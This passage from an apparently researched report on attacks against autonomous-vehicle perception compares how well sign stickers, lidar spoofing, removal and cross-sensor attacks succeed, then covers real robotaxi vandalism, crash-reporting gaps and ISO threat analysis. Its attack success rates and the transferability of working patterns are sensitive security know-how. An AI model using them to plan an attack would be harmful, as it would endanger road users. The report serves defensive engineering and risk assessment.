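
SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

m = d / (v × t)

The car's approach to the sign is split into n distance bands, and f₁ to fₙ are the shares of frames in each band in which the attack succeeds. The car travels at speed v and can first detect the sign at distance d, and the system must detect a sign for at least time t to memorise it. Together, d, v and t determine m, the number of chances to memorise the sign. If an attack succeeds in half the frames of every band and m is 5, a hiding attack has a 3% chance of success and an appearing attack 97%.

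To apply the hiding formula, the researchers printed the three attacks again and filmed them outdoors, this time with full knowledge of the detector:

| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
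| Average of all bands | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

Between 5 and 10 metres, RP2 hides the sign in only 10% of frames, so the car still has a good chance of detecting the sign and displaying it. The average over all frames doesn't show this and makes RP2 look like a fairly good attack.

### Where the memory model may mislead

A vehicle that has to brake by itself needs about 13 metres for braking alone at 30 mph, so detecting a stop sign at 10 metres is too late. Under SysHA, an attack counts as failed even if the car detects the sign only at 7 metres. At 30 mph and with t at one second, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of 15% over the whole approach, but 85% if only the bands beyond 15 metres count. The study concerned driver assistance displays, for which a late sign is better than none, so its low figures don't carry over to driverless vehicles.

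The formulas also multiply the rates as if the chances were independent, but the same sticker is on the sign throughout. If all 20 chances in the simplified example succeeded or failed together, the sticker would hide the sign in 90% of approaches instead of 12%. The true figure probably lies in between.

The low test speed also helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The cars on the roof therefore had about six times as many chances to memorise each sign as they would have had on an ordinary street, where some of the failed attacks might succeed.

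Spatial memorisation also can't explain all the failed attacks. The fourth car showed no memorisation and still resisted every attack, while the car that two attacks fooled does have it. That car's detector may be weaker on stop signs. Wang and colleagues can only speculate about the reason because the software is closed. They can rule out help from maps, because the test signs had only just been put up on a car park roof and weren't on any map.

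Their comparison of hiding and appearing attacks from the same SIB paper supports the asymmetry. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as the appearing attack, measured by frames. With memory included, the appearing attack succeeded more often, at 87.6% against 45.1% for the hiding attack. When the attacker did not know the detectors' internals, the figures were 64.2% and 12.4%.

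These values are calculated, but the posters of Ma and colleagues worked on real cars. In the tests behind their 97% figure, the researchers drove past false speed limit and "Children Crossing" signs ten times per scenario, moving the car away after each run to clear its memory. The false sign then appeared on the dashboard or the central screen. Spatial memorisation protects a car against missing signs but makes false ones harder to remove, because a defence has to block the false sign in every frame.

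### Nine lidar detectors under the same attack

Researchers who want to compare many lidar detectors under the same attack usually have to simulate it. *ATLAS* does this by altering the point clouds from 195 recorded drives in the Waymo Open Dataset, each about 20 seconds long, and running nine detectors from academic research on them. The reported success rates are for the detection models alone and don't describe Waymo's own vehicles.

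The injection attacks used the points of real recorded cars, pasted into other scenes 15 to 20 metres ahead of the vehicle and up to 3 metres to the side. Any points that a real object would have blocked from view were deleted. The false car either kept a constant distance from the vehicle or stood still while the vehicle approached.

For the removal attacks, they deleted points in a sector around a real car, using the removal rates that Sato and colleagues had measured with a real laser. The rates were 100% for a 20-degree sector and 90% for a 60-degree sector. Attacks of 3.2 seconds alternated with undisturbed periods of the same length.

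The table gives the results for five of the nine detectors. Accuracy is the detector's score out of 100 on unaltered data. The false car is stationary and has 500 to 1,000 points, the hardest injection setting.

| Detector | Scans used at once | Accuracy | False car detected | Real car missed, 20° sector | Real car missed, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
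| LoGoNet (lidar and camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Across all nine detectors, injection succeeded in 32% to 54% of cases in this setting, and removal with the 20-degree sector succeeded in 94% to 100%. Removal succeeded so often because no points were left in that sector. The removal rate counts only scans in which the simulated laser fired, and the real device sometimes failed to fire. With the 60-degree sector, a tenth of the points remained, and the best detectors found about half of the cars.

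Both rates use a strict threshold, counting a car as detected only if the detector's box overlaps the correct one by at least 0.7. A vehicle might well brake for a false car whose box overlaps by only 0.5, so the injection rates may understate the danger. The removal rates may overstate it, because they count a real car as missed if the detector's box is slightly out of place.

For most detectors, even a confidence cut-off of 0.7, far above those typically used, would have let through at least a fifth of the false cars.

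### Why better detectors accept more false cars

The detectors that best withstood removal were generally the easiest to fool with injection. *ATLAS* ranked the nine detectors by both kinds of robustness, and one ranking explained 87% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.87). The relation may be weaker in general, because nine is a small sample and several of the detectors are versions of the same design.

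The paper attributes this vulnerability to a common training method. To show a detector more cars, engineers cut the points of labelled cars out of some scenes and paste them into others, often without checking whether a real lidar could have measured them there. An injection attack does much the same thing, so a detector that has learned to report pasted cars in training will presumably report injected ones on the road as well.

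Another possible explanation was that detectors with a memory of earlier scans carry the false points forward, making the error worse. In a test of this explanation, adding a memory to the start of a detector that works on one scan at a time improved accuracy and helped slightly against removal, but in most settings it made injection somewhat more successful. Each attack in this test affected only one scan, so errors building up over time could not explain the result.

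This evidence for the training explanation is indirect. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would test the explanation more directly. If it is right, a manufacturer could reduce the weakness by changing the training, without new sensors.

Detectors that combine several scans still rely mostly on the latest one. For a detector using four scans, the success rate of a removal attack rose from zero to about 47% with the first attacked scan and reached about 90% when all four were attacked. The rate fell to about 15% with the next undisturbed scan, although three of the four scans still came from the attack. An attacker who loses aim for a tenth of a second may therefore reveal the hidden car.

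### Several lidars on one roof

A second lidar can help against removal attacks because an attack on one sensor leaves the other's points in place. *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues) tests this with a simulated vehicle in a digital twin of Tokyo's Shinjuku district. The vehicle used Autoware's perception software and had one, two or three lidars on its roof. Autoware merges the point clouds before it looks for objects, so the second lidar's points fill the gap that the attack leaves in the first lidar's point cloud.

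They simulated two attacks on the central lidar. One deleted all points in a sector up to 40 degrees wide, and the other moved up to 400 of an object's points by one to three metres. At full strength, the first attack hid vehicles about 65% less often with two lidars than with one, and about 83% less often with three. For the second attack, the reductions were about 75% and 83%. For example, an attack that hides 60 of 100 vehicles from a single lidar would hide about 10 from a system with three.

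The tests provide almost no evidence about pedestrians, because even without an attack, the detector found fewer than 5% of the simulated pedestrians when using a single lidar. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the detector having been trained on real people but tested on a virtual figure.

The tests covered attacks on only one lidar at a time, which may be optimistic. In the two-lidar version, the sensors sat 7 centimetres apart, one above the other. A laser beam more than 7 centimetres wide when it reaches the car would hit both, and continuous fire does not need to match the timing of either. In the three-lidar version, the outer sensors were 55 centimetres from the central one. Spacing lidars widely, or using models with different pulse fingerprints, would probably give more protection than stacking two identical ones.

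Merging also does nothing against injection, because false points from one lidar stay in the merged cloud. The software would have to compare the sensors and discard whatever only one of them reports, but then an attacker could hide a real object by attacking one sensor. Suppose an attack on either of two sensors succeeds half the time, independently. The chances for an attacker who tries both are:

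| Rule for reporting an object | Real object hidden | False object reported |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | 25% | 75% |
| Both sensors must agree | 75% | 25% |

The same trade-off appears in the cars that memorise signs, which accept a sign after one detection. Which rule is safer depends on what the vehicle does next. Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than stopping unnecessarily, but an unnecessary stop on a motorway can also kill someone.

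### When camera, lidar and radar have to agree

Fooling two kinds of sensor together should be harder than fooling one, since a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't change the camera image. How much this helps depends on how the software combines the data. *SoK*, the review of 48 studies, distinguishes two main approaches. Early fusion combines low-level data before detection, for example by projecting each lidar point onto the camera image and attaching the image features found there. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches the boxes the detectors produce.

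The results for LoGoNet, the only model in *ATLAS* that combines lidar and camera, give little reason to think that fusion solves the problem. The attacks altered only the lidar data, so the hidden cars were still in the camera images. LoGoNet nevertheless missed the car in every scan with a 20-degree removal, as did half of the eight lidar-only detectors. Apparently, it had learned to use the camera as a supplement to the lidar and could not detect a car from the image alone. These results can't be generalized to all fusion systems, and a late-fusion system might have kept the camera's detection.

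Radar may not provide an independent backup either. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five methods that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. In simulation, they disturbed one sensor at a time, using eight manipulations of the camera image and three of the radar data. Moderate disturbances of the camera made the results much worse, even though the radar data was intact. Disturbing the radar had much less effect.

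Zhou and colleagues explain that these methods depend heavily on the dense camera image and filter the sparse radar points. The radar attacks may look weak mainly because the software uses the radar so little. Most of the camera manipulations were forms of blur, which dirt on the lens could also cause, so a manufacturer can test for dependence on the camera without building any attacks.

### Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

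An attacker can also try to satisfy the cross-check. A camera measures a car's direction well but its distance poorly, so if it detects a car straight ahead, lidar points at 20 metres and at 30 metres may both seem to fit. The region of space that matches the car's outline in the image is a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off.

In the frustum attack of 2022, researchers placed false lidar points inside this region, in front of or behind a real car. Cosmos' *Warning* reports that this can shift the car's perceived position by several metres, so that adaptive cruise control might react as if the car ahead were speeding up or slowing down. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that the attack worked against all eight perception algorithms tested, some using lidar alone and others lidar with a camera.

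Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers, suggested stereo cameras as a remedy because they measure distance independently. That would help against lidar spoofing, but an attacker could also disrupt the stereo distance measurement with repeating patterns that mislead stereo matching.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated a false object in both camera and lidar data. In 400 scenes from KITTI, they pasted a car or pedestrian into the camera image and added matching points to the lidar data. The detector reported the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

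It is hard to tell how much the false image contributed. The detector, PointPillars, was designed for lidar, and in the earlier simulations of injection without random timing, false points alone caused a false car detection in 80% to 100% of cases. Khan and Hasan also edited the data directly instead of building the attack. On a road, the attacker would have to project an image and inject false lidar points in exactly the same direction, update both as the car moves, and keep them synchronised to within about a tenth of a second.

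A solid object needs no synchronisation because both sensors measure it. In 2021, researchers 3D-printed objects that evaded every fusion detector they tested, according to *Safety in Embodied AI*. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses generative models to design a pedestrian-like figure that both a camera detector and a camera-lidar detector miss. It reports high success rates, but only in simulation, with the figure at a fixed distance and in four orientations. The method also needs the detectors' confidence scores after every attempt. Outsiders can't normally read these scores from a production car, so an attacker would have to develop the figure on another system and hope that it also works on the car.

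### Which errors reach the planner

An error that survives fusion still has to change what the vehicle does. The most thorough account of this is the other *SoK*, the 2025 systematisation of 121 papers on sensor attacks. For each kind of attack, two experts drew a graph from the first wrong measurement to the physical result and wrote down the conditions for each step. Some of the conditions are:

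| Error | What must also hold | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A real object disappears | It is close and stays missing in nearly every frame | Collision |
| A false object appears | It is close to the vehicle, or seems about to cross its path | Hard braking |
| A sign disappears | The vehicle has no map data that includes the sign | Breach of traffic rules |
| Another car's predicted path is wrong | The error lasts, and that car is interacting with the vehicle | Braking or collision |
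| The vehicle misjudges its own position | The other position sensors do not correct the error | Leaving the road |

The main obstacle for removal attacks is sustaining the error. Tracking software is designed to tolerate occasional missed detections and keeps an object on its list for a while after the detector misses it. The experts therefore rated an attack as only moderately continuous if it worked in fewer than 90% of frames.

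In an injection attack, a false object has to seem close to trigger hard braking, but close objects produce many lidar points, which makes them harder to fake. The graphs show that an attacker could instead create a false car farther away that appears to be moving into the vehicle's path. The prediction software would extrapolate that movement, and the vehicle might brake for a collision predicted to happen in a second or two.

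Later stages can also turn a minor error into a larger one. In one test on recorded data, the label of a nearby car was changed to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and then deleted the original car along with its history. The prediction software had too little data on the new object to forecast its movement, even though nothing had hidden the car.

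Other software in a complete system can stop an attack that works in a simplified test. In one published attack, objects around a parked car caused small detection errors, which led a prediction model to wrongly predict that the car would move. According to *SoK*, Apollo would ignore this false movement because it does not predict the paths of objects that move too slowly. The original test used a detector connected directly to a prediction model, without this rule.

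Tests of complete systems remain rare. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that the systematisation covers, researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion. The graphs help to find missing tests, but they don't show how likely each step is. Only 53% of 15 surveyed experts thought that the graphs represented uncertainty well enough. The graphs are also designed for systems with separate modules for detection, tracking and planning, so they don't cover networks that turn sensor data directly into steering.

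### Anomaly detection and its false alarms

Many attacks leave traces that software can look for. A patch may make an object appear in one frame and vanish in the next, or place a stop sign where none belongs. False lidar points may lie behind a solid wall. *SoK* classifies methods that look for such traces as consistency checks and predicts that they will work best outdoors in scenes with many features to compare. These checks rely on most attackers being unable to control an error precisely or keep it up for long.

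Detecting attacks from inconsistent sensor data is difficult because ordinary streets also produce such data. An advertisement on a bus may show the camera a person where the lidar measures a flat surface, and a shop window can create lidar points behind a wall. A useful check has to distinguish attacks from these cases, but *SoK* gives no false alarm rates for the methods it lists.

The false-alarm rate per scan must be very low because a lidar that scans ten times a second produces 36,000 scans an hour. If a check wrongly flags one scan in 10,000, it raises three or four false alarms an hour. If a vehicle is attacked once in 100,000 hours of driving, the check will raise about 360,000 false alarms for every correct one, even if it catches every attack.

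The software could wait for five suspicious scans in a row. That would remove nearly all false alarms if they occurred at random, but a shop window can cause the same error in scan after scan. Waiting also takes half a second, in which a car at 60 km/h travels about 8 metres.

How many false alarms a manufacturer can accept depends on how the vehicle responds to them. Slowing down slightly three times an hour would annoy passengers, but braking hard that often would be dangerous. Zhou and colleagues recommend that a system estimate each sensor's current reliability and shift weight from unreliable sensors to the others. This is gentler than stopping, but it requires models that can work with the remaining sensors alone, and the tests of fusion suggest that current models often can't.

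### The average attack and the best one

These results give a manufacturer good reason to doubt that published success rates apply to its cars. A hiding attack that works in half of all frames may almost never remove a sign from a dashboard, and attacks that transferred well between research models mostly failed on the production cars. For hiding attacks, laboratory rates overstate the average threat, at least to driver assistance displays. We can't say the same of appearing attacks, because the false signs of Ma and colleagues worked as well on real cars as on research models.

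However, the 6.67% is an average over cars and patterns that researchers chose, whereas an attacker can look for a combination that works. Wang and colleagues tested 14 signs in a little over two hours on a car that anyone could borrow or rent. On the car that proved vulnerable, two of the six stop-sign patterns worked in every run. Other cars with the same camera and software would presumably react the same way, so someone who found such a pattern could use it against all of them.

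For that manufacturer, the claim that stickers cannot hide a stop sign from its cars is false, despite the 28 failed combinations. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the company. A software update may have fixed it since, but the company would have to repeat the tests to know, and each later update could bring the weakness back.

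## What records from public roads show about real attacks

Searches of news reports, the web and research papers on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone using a patch, a light, a laser or a mirror to deceive an automated vehicle in service on a public road. They found only demonstrations by researchers and a good deal of vandalism. In one demonstration, on the roof of an empty car park, Wang and colleagues used their own stickers to hide a stop sign from a production car. These three searches are weak evidence that no real attack has happened, and they would miss any attack that nobody recognised.

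### Cones, eggs and arson

People do interfere with driverless cars on purpose, but by much cruder means. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver has repeatedly pulled his car in front of Waymo cars, boxed them in with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. Police link him to at least 30 eggings since September 2026, when Waymo began offering rides in the city, according to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf). Waymo put the cost at roughly $2,000, but the district attorney's office did not press charges because it saw no damage and therefore no crime.

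As Tangermann describes it, the cars detected the cones correctly and stayed where they were because their software treats cones as marking a no-go zone. Since perception worked, the cones were not an adversarial condition in the sense used here. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites research on this kind of weakness, in which harmless-looking conditions force cautious planning software to stop and stay stopped. A perfect detector would not prevent these stops. It also would not help if a prankster held up a genuine stop sign at the roadside, because the car would detect the sign correctly and stop unnecessarily.

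Tangermann also writes that protesters have paralysed Waymo cars by obstructing their cameras with cones. This does fit the definition, since someone placed the cone to make perception fail. So people have already created crude adversarial conditions on public roads, though deception of a car's perception there remains unconfirmed. A car can detect a blocked camera and stop, but if it is deceived into perceiving an empty road, nothing prompts it to stop.

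Other people attack the vehicle itself. Tangermann lists robotaxis set on fire during riots, slashed tyres and graffiti. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 for allegedly attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood in the middle of the day while a bystander filmed. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), published the same month, reports vandalism that put a passenger in danger.

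These cases show that some people are hostile enough to robotaxis to commit crimes against them in front of witnesses, so a manufacturer can't argue that nobody would want to attack one. But anyone who only wants to stop a robotaxi can do it with a cone, without a laser or any knowledge of machine learning, which may be part of the reason no optical attack has come to light. The existence of this easier method is less reassuring about someone who wants a car to hit a pedestrian, because a cone can't do that.

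### Deceptive scenes that nobody arranged

A scene can also cause perception errors by accident, as with the highway sign that sets off emergency braking or the striped fence that misleads a stereo camera. A stop sign printed on an advertisement would pose much the same problem for a camera as the posters of Ma and colleagues, and a realistic mural of a road could hide the wall it is painted on.

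A manufacturer can collect such scenes in ordinary driving, but cannot use them to estimate how often people will deliberately try to deceive a vehicle. The scenes also make real attacks harder to recognise. If a car brakes for an object that isn't there and an engineer finds a shop window nearby, the engineer will probably conclude that the window caused the braking, which is usually correct.

### Lasers pointed at aircraft

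Aviation has an official count of people aiming light at moving vehicles. Pilots in the United States reported 10,994 laser strikes in 2025, about 30 a day, according to *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026), a release from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). These strikes happen despite FAA fines of up to $11,000 per violation and criminal penalties of up to five years in prison and $250,000.

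Few laser strikes on aircraft lead to reported injuries. Pilots had reported 313 injuries since 2010 when the FAA published *Dangerous Laser Strikes Increase to Highest Numbers* (2024), and 337 two years later. Pilots reported 23,834 strikes in 2024 and 2025, so the 24 additional injuries amount to roughly one for every thousand strikes.

The comparison with road vehicles works best for crude dazzling, because shining a laser pointer at a robotaxi's camera takes no more skill than shining it at a helicopter, and the car is much closer. It works poorly for patches and lidar spoofing, since both take preparation and spoofing also requires special equipment.

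Motives differ too. NBC DFW (2025) quotes an explanation that they range from people who don't know how powerful their laser is to people who aim at aircraft intentionally. Someone playing with a laser pointer may not want to impair a pilot's vision, and might never think of attacking a car's lidar. But some strikes have a clear purpose. The FAA describes a suspected drug runner on the Mexican border who aimed a laser at a police aircraft to distract its pilot.

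The aircraft count also depends on pilots seeing the light and reporting it, and the FAA credits a "strong pilot reporting culture" for its data. A driverless car has no driver to report an attack, and a passenger would not see an infrared laser. If robotaxis were attacked as often as aircraft, far fewer of the attacks would appear in official records.

The laser figures are counts of reports, not rates per flight or per mile, and they cover a different act, so they can't be used as an estimate of the attack rate on roads. They do rule out the general assumption that people won't interfere with traffic by optical means when it is dangerous, illegal and brings them no obvious gain.

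### What 271 million miles without a known attack prove

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−λm), and the 95% upper bound follows as it did for the 10,000 scenes without a miss:

e^(−λm) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3 / m = 3 / 271.3 million ≈ 1.1 per 100 million miles

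The bound limits how often attacks happen per mile. This rate corresponds to the unknown share *a* in the earlier formula for the probability of failure, except that *a* is per encounter.

Even if the bound of 1.1 attacks per 100 million miles is correct, it allows two or three attacks a year on Waymo's fleet. Stumpf reports that the fleet adds 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year.

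The bound also assumes that every attack was recognised. If people recognise only a share r of attacks, it becomes

λ ≈ 3 / (r × m)

With r at 1 in 100, the bound is 100 times higher. The table applies both assumptions to Waymo's mileage in each area, on the premise that none of them had a known attack:

| Area | Driverless miles through June 2026 | Upper bound per 100 million miles, every attack recognised | Upper bound, 1 in 100 recognised |
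|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 3.3 | 330 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 3.6 | 360 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 4.5 | 450 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 14 | 1,400 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 35 | 3,500 |
| All areas | 271.3 million | 1.1 | 110 |

The figure for all areas is useful for a new city only if attackers there behave like those in the cities it covers. Denver contributed no miles to the total because the service started there after June, yet within three months the city had one of the most persistent saboteurs on record.

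Injury data support a more robust calculation, because a serious crash is much harder to overlook than an attack. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three such crashes. In the worst case, if unrecognised attacks caused all three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious crashes caused by attacks would be about 2.9 per 100 million miles. The human benchmark for serious crashes of all causes is 21 per 100 million miles.

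So any attacks that took place seriously injured people at a rate far below that of ordinary human driving, and this conclusion doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. However, Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, and the result covers only the attackers the fleet has met so far.

### What crash reports leave out

Companies that make or run automated vehicles in the United States have to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. The duty applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end:

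| Event | Automated driving system | Driver assistance that steers and brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report on this ground |
| Damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage | Monthly report if the vehicle struck something or was the only one involved | No report |
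| Unnecessary stop or missed sign without a crash | No report | No report |

The last row covers most of what a successful attack would do. In Sato and colleagues' injection test, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that did not exist. On a public road, the company would have to report such a stop only if it led to a crash. The order also counts a vehicle as involved if its braking contributes to a crash between other road users, so NHTSA should receive reports of some crashes that an attack causes indirectly.

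Crash reports have no obvious place to record an attack. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the public files include the vehicle, the road surface, the object the vehicle hit, whether police investigated, and a narrative. The overview mentions no entry for interference with sensors. A company that suspected an attack would presumably describe it in the narrative. It must update its report when it receives new information, but NHTSA does not require it to take further steps to gather any, so it doesn't have to look for an attack.

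Companies may also claim confidentiality for parts of the narrative and for whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the public then sees a redaction mark. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objected to this in comments to NHTSA, because researchers need the narratives to understand how crashes happened. Without the redactions, reading every narrative would be feasible, since *SoK*, the review of 48 studies, counts only 617 reported crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and May 2024.

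But even a complete narrative may not reveal an attack. A false obstacle that makes a car brake hard would typically cause a rear-end collision, which is the most common type of injury crash in Waymo's data (88 of roughly 180 crashes with any reported injury). There is no evidence that an attack caused any of these collisions, but if one had, the crash would look as if the driver behind had been following too closely.

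Physical evidence is just as incomplete, because an attack with light, unlike one with a sticker, leaves nothing at the roadside. The vehicle's recordings might contain traces, such as a region of scattered lidar points, but the company holds those recordings and the public files don't include them.

Records are even worse for ordinary cars with driver assistance. NHTSA notes that many of these cars record little about a crash, and that the manufacturer may never learn of it unless the owner gets in touch. If a sign failed to appear on the dashboard, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, the regulator would have no record of it.

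### Why the rate will not stay constant

The exposure bound assumes that attacks, like punctures, happen at much the same rate every year. The aircraft figures suggest that the rate of deliberate interference can change sharply. In the FAA's yearly table, laser reports fell from 7,398 in 2016 to 5,663 in 2018, then rose to 13,304 in 2023, when they were 41% higher than the year before. They fell again in the next two years. Changes in reporting habits may explain some of this, but a forecast of 2023 reports based on the 2018 figure would still have been far too low.

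Attacks on robotaxis could rise faster than that. The Denver incidents began in the same month as the service, and press coverage has described the method, so others could copy it. Published tools could also make optical attacks easier, and attacks on a larger fleet are more newsworthy, so the number of attacks per mile may grow as robotaxis drive more miles.

Attacks would also tend to come in clusters, because a pattern that works on one car will probably work on the rest of its fleet. The formula assumes that attacks are independent. If they cluster, a long period without attacks is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nobody has found a working pattern yet.

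### Logs that would make attacks visible

A manufacturer could recognise a larger share of attacks by keeping the data that attacks disturb, which ordinary processing often discards. Counting the returns that a lidar rejects for a wrong fingerprint, and recording their direction, would reveal many attempts to inject points, including failed ones. Cameras that merge several exposures could record when one exposure doesn't match the others, which is characteristic of the pulsed-light attack.

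Storing all raw sensor data from 4 million miles a week is hardly practical, so the vehicle would keep a short recording from every sensor when something unusual happens. Hard braking for an object that only one sensor detected is a good trigger. A hiding attack is harder to catch because the car drives on. For these attacks, the vehicle could compare its detections with the map and save the images whenever it doesn't detect a stop sign that is on the map.

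Comparing records from different vehicles would help detect attacks that stay in place. One car may miss a sign because of glare, but if twelve cars miss it over two days in different light, the sign should be inspected. This method works poorly against a laser that an attacker uses only once. It would also flag many faded signs and shop windows, which a person would have to sort from attacks.

Regulators could add a field for suspected sensor interference to the crash form and ask companies to summarize suspicious events that did not end in a crash. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely on companies to publish reports of attacks on their own products. Companies have a legitimate reason to hesitate, since a detailed report could teach others the method, but they could give NHTSA the details in confidence and publish only the number of cases.

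A manufacturer can also measure r by staging attacks on a closed road without telling the engineers who review the logs, then counting how many they find. If they find 45 of 50, r is about 0.9 for attacks of that kind, and the exposure bound rises only from 1.1 to about 1.2 per 100 million miles once the fleet has driven that far with the same logging. The value of r remains unknown for kinds of attack that nobody has thought to stage.

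## Threat analysis under vehicle safety and security rules

Nobody knows how often people will attack a vehicle's sensors, but engineers still have to decide which attacks to defend against. Under ISO 21448, they can express the limit of tolerable risk as a frequency, and one of the standard's examples is one accident in a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. To show that the vehicle stays within the limit, the manufacturer might drive it for a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. This test can't show that the risk from attacks is within the limit, because ordinary driving doesn't include an attacker.

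Security engineers judge how much effort an attack takes instead of estimating how often it will happen. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), known as ISO/SAE 21434, expresses risk through impact and attack feasibility, which is how easily an attack can be carried out successfully. Feasibility replaces probability in the analysis but isn't a probability, because an easy attack may never happen if nobody wants to carry it out. A feasibility rating, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether attacks will happen.

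### How four standards divide the work

Each of the four main standards covers a different cause of danger. The right-hand column applies them to a stop sign that the vehicle misses because someone has put a sticker on it.

| Standard | What it covers | The sticker on the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Outside, since nothing is broken |
| ISO 21448 | Weaknesses of the intended function, without a fault | The detector's weakness is inside, but cybersecurity threats are outside |
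| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity | Inside, if the sticker counts as an attack on the vehicle |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Unsafe behaviour caused by AI elements | The missed sign is inside |

ISO 21448 lists hazards and the standards responsible for them. The list assigns the effects of passive infrastructure and weather mainly to ISO 21448 itself, and attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. If an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, both entries seem to apply, because the sign is passive infrastructure and the sticker is an attack.

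In a company, this can mean that nobody takes responsibility. The safety team can point out that ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and the security team can reply that the problem must lie with perception because the attacker never touched the vehicle's electronics.

The security team's reply doesn't fit the definitions in its own standard. ISO/SAE defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions that realise a threat, and the definition doesn't require access to any electronics. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attack can exploit, and a weakness is any "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". A detector that a printed pattern can fool has such a characteristic. However, ISO/SAE's examples of weaknesses are mostly conventional ones, such as missing requirements, software defects and outdated encryption, so an engineer who works from them could easily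 overlook the detector.

The safety team can't hand the problem over to the security team either. Abrecht and colleagues treat the adversarial patch as a triggering condition under ISO 21448, and stickers that nobody meant as an attack clearly fall under that standard. If a sticker hides a sign from the detector, the safety team has to fix the detector whether or not the sticker was meant as an attack.

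On paper, two of the standards can cover the sticker, but neither team can deal with it alone. The safety team can retrain the detector but has no method for judging attackers. The security team has that method, but encryption and passwords can't protect a traffic sign. ISO/SAE notes that coordination with other disciplines can help, but leaves it to the manufacturer to name someone responsible.

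The newest of the four standards, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), offers a way around the dispute. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from output insufficiencies of AI, and a missed stop sign is an output insufficiency whether or not an attacker caused it. The next edition of ISO 21448 probably won't settle the dispute, because ISO's listed scope for the revision still excludes cybersecurity threats.

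The roadside laser is easier to classify. It feeds false signals into the lidar, an electronic component of the vehicle, so the attack falls under ISO/SAE 21434.

### Analysing the sticker step by step

ISO/SAE 21434 calls its procedure threat analysis and risk assessment. For the sticker, it could go like this:

1. **Asset.** An asset is an object that has value or contributes to value. Systems outside the vehicle are outside the standard's scope, so the asset is the detector's list of signs and not the stop sign itself. The property to protect is the list's integrity, meaning that it matches the street.
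2. **Damage scenario.** This is a harmful consequence for a road user. The vehicle drives through an intersection without stopping and hits a cyclist.
3. **Threat scenario.** This is what could compromise the asset and so lead to the damage. Someone makes the stop sign disappear from the list.
4. **Attack path.** These are the attacker's actions. The attacker finds a pattern that hides the sign from this model of car, prints it and puts it on a real sign. Infrared light on the sign would be another path to the same threat scenario, with its own rating.
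5. **Impact.** Analysts rate the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy as severe, major, moderate or negligible. Since the cyclist could die, the safety impact is severe. ISO/SAE defines impact as the size of the harm, so it stays severe even if cyclists rarely use the intersection.
6. **Feasibility.** Analysts rate the effort for each attack path on a scale with four levels, from very low to high feasibility.
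7. **Risk.** A matrix combines impact and feasibility. In a widely used example, the risk runs from 1 to 5. For a severe impact, it is 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high.
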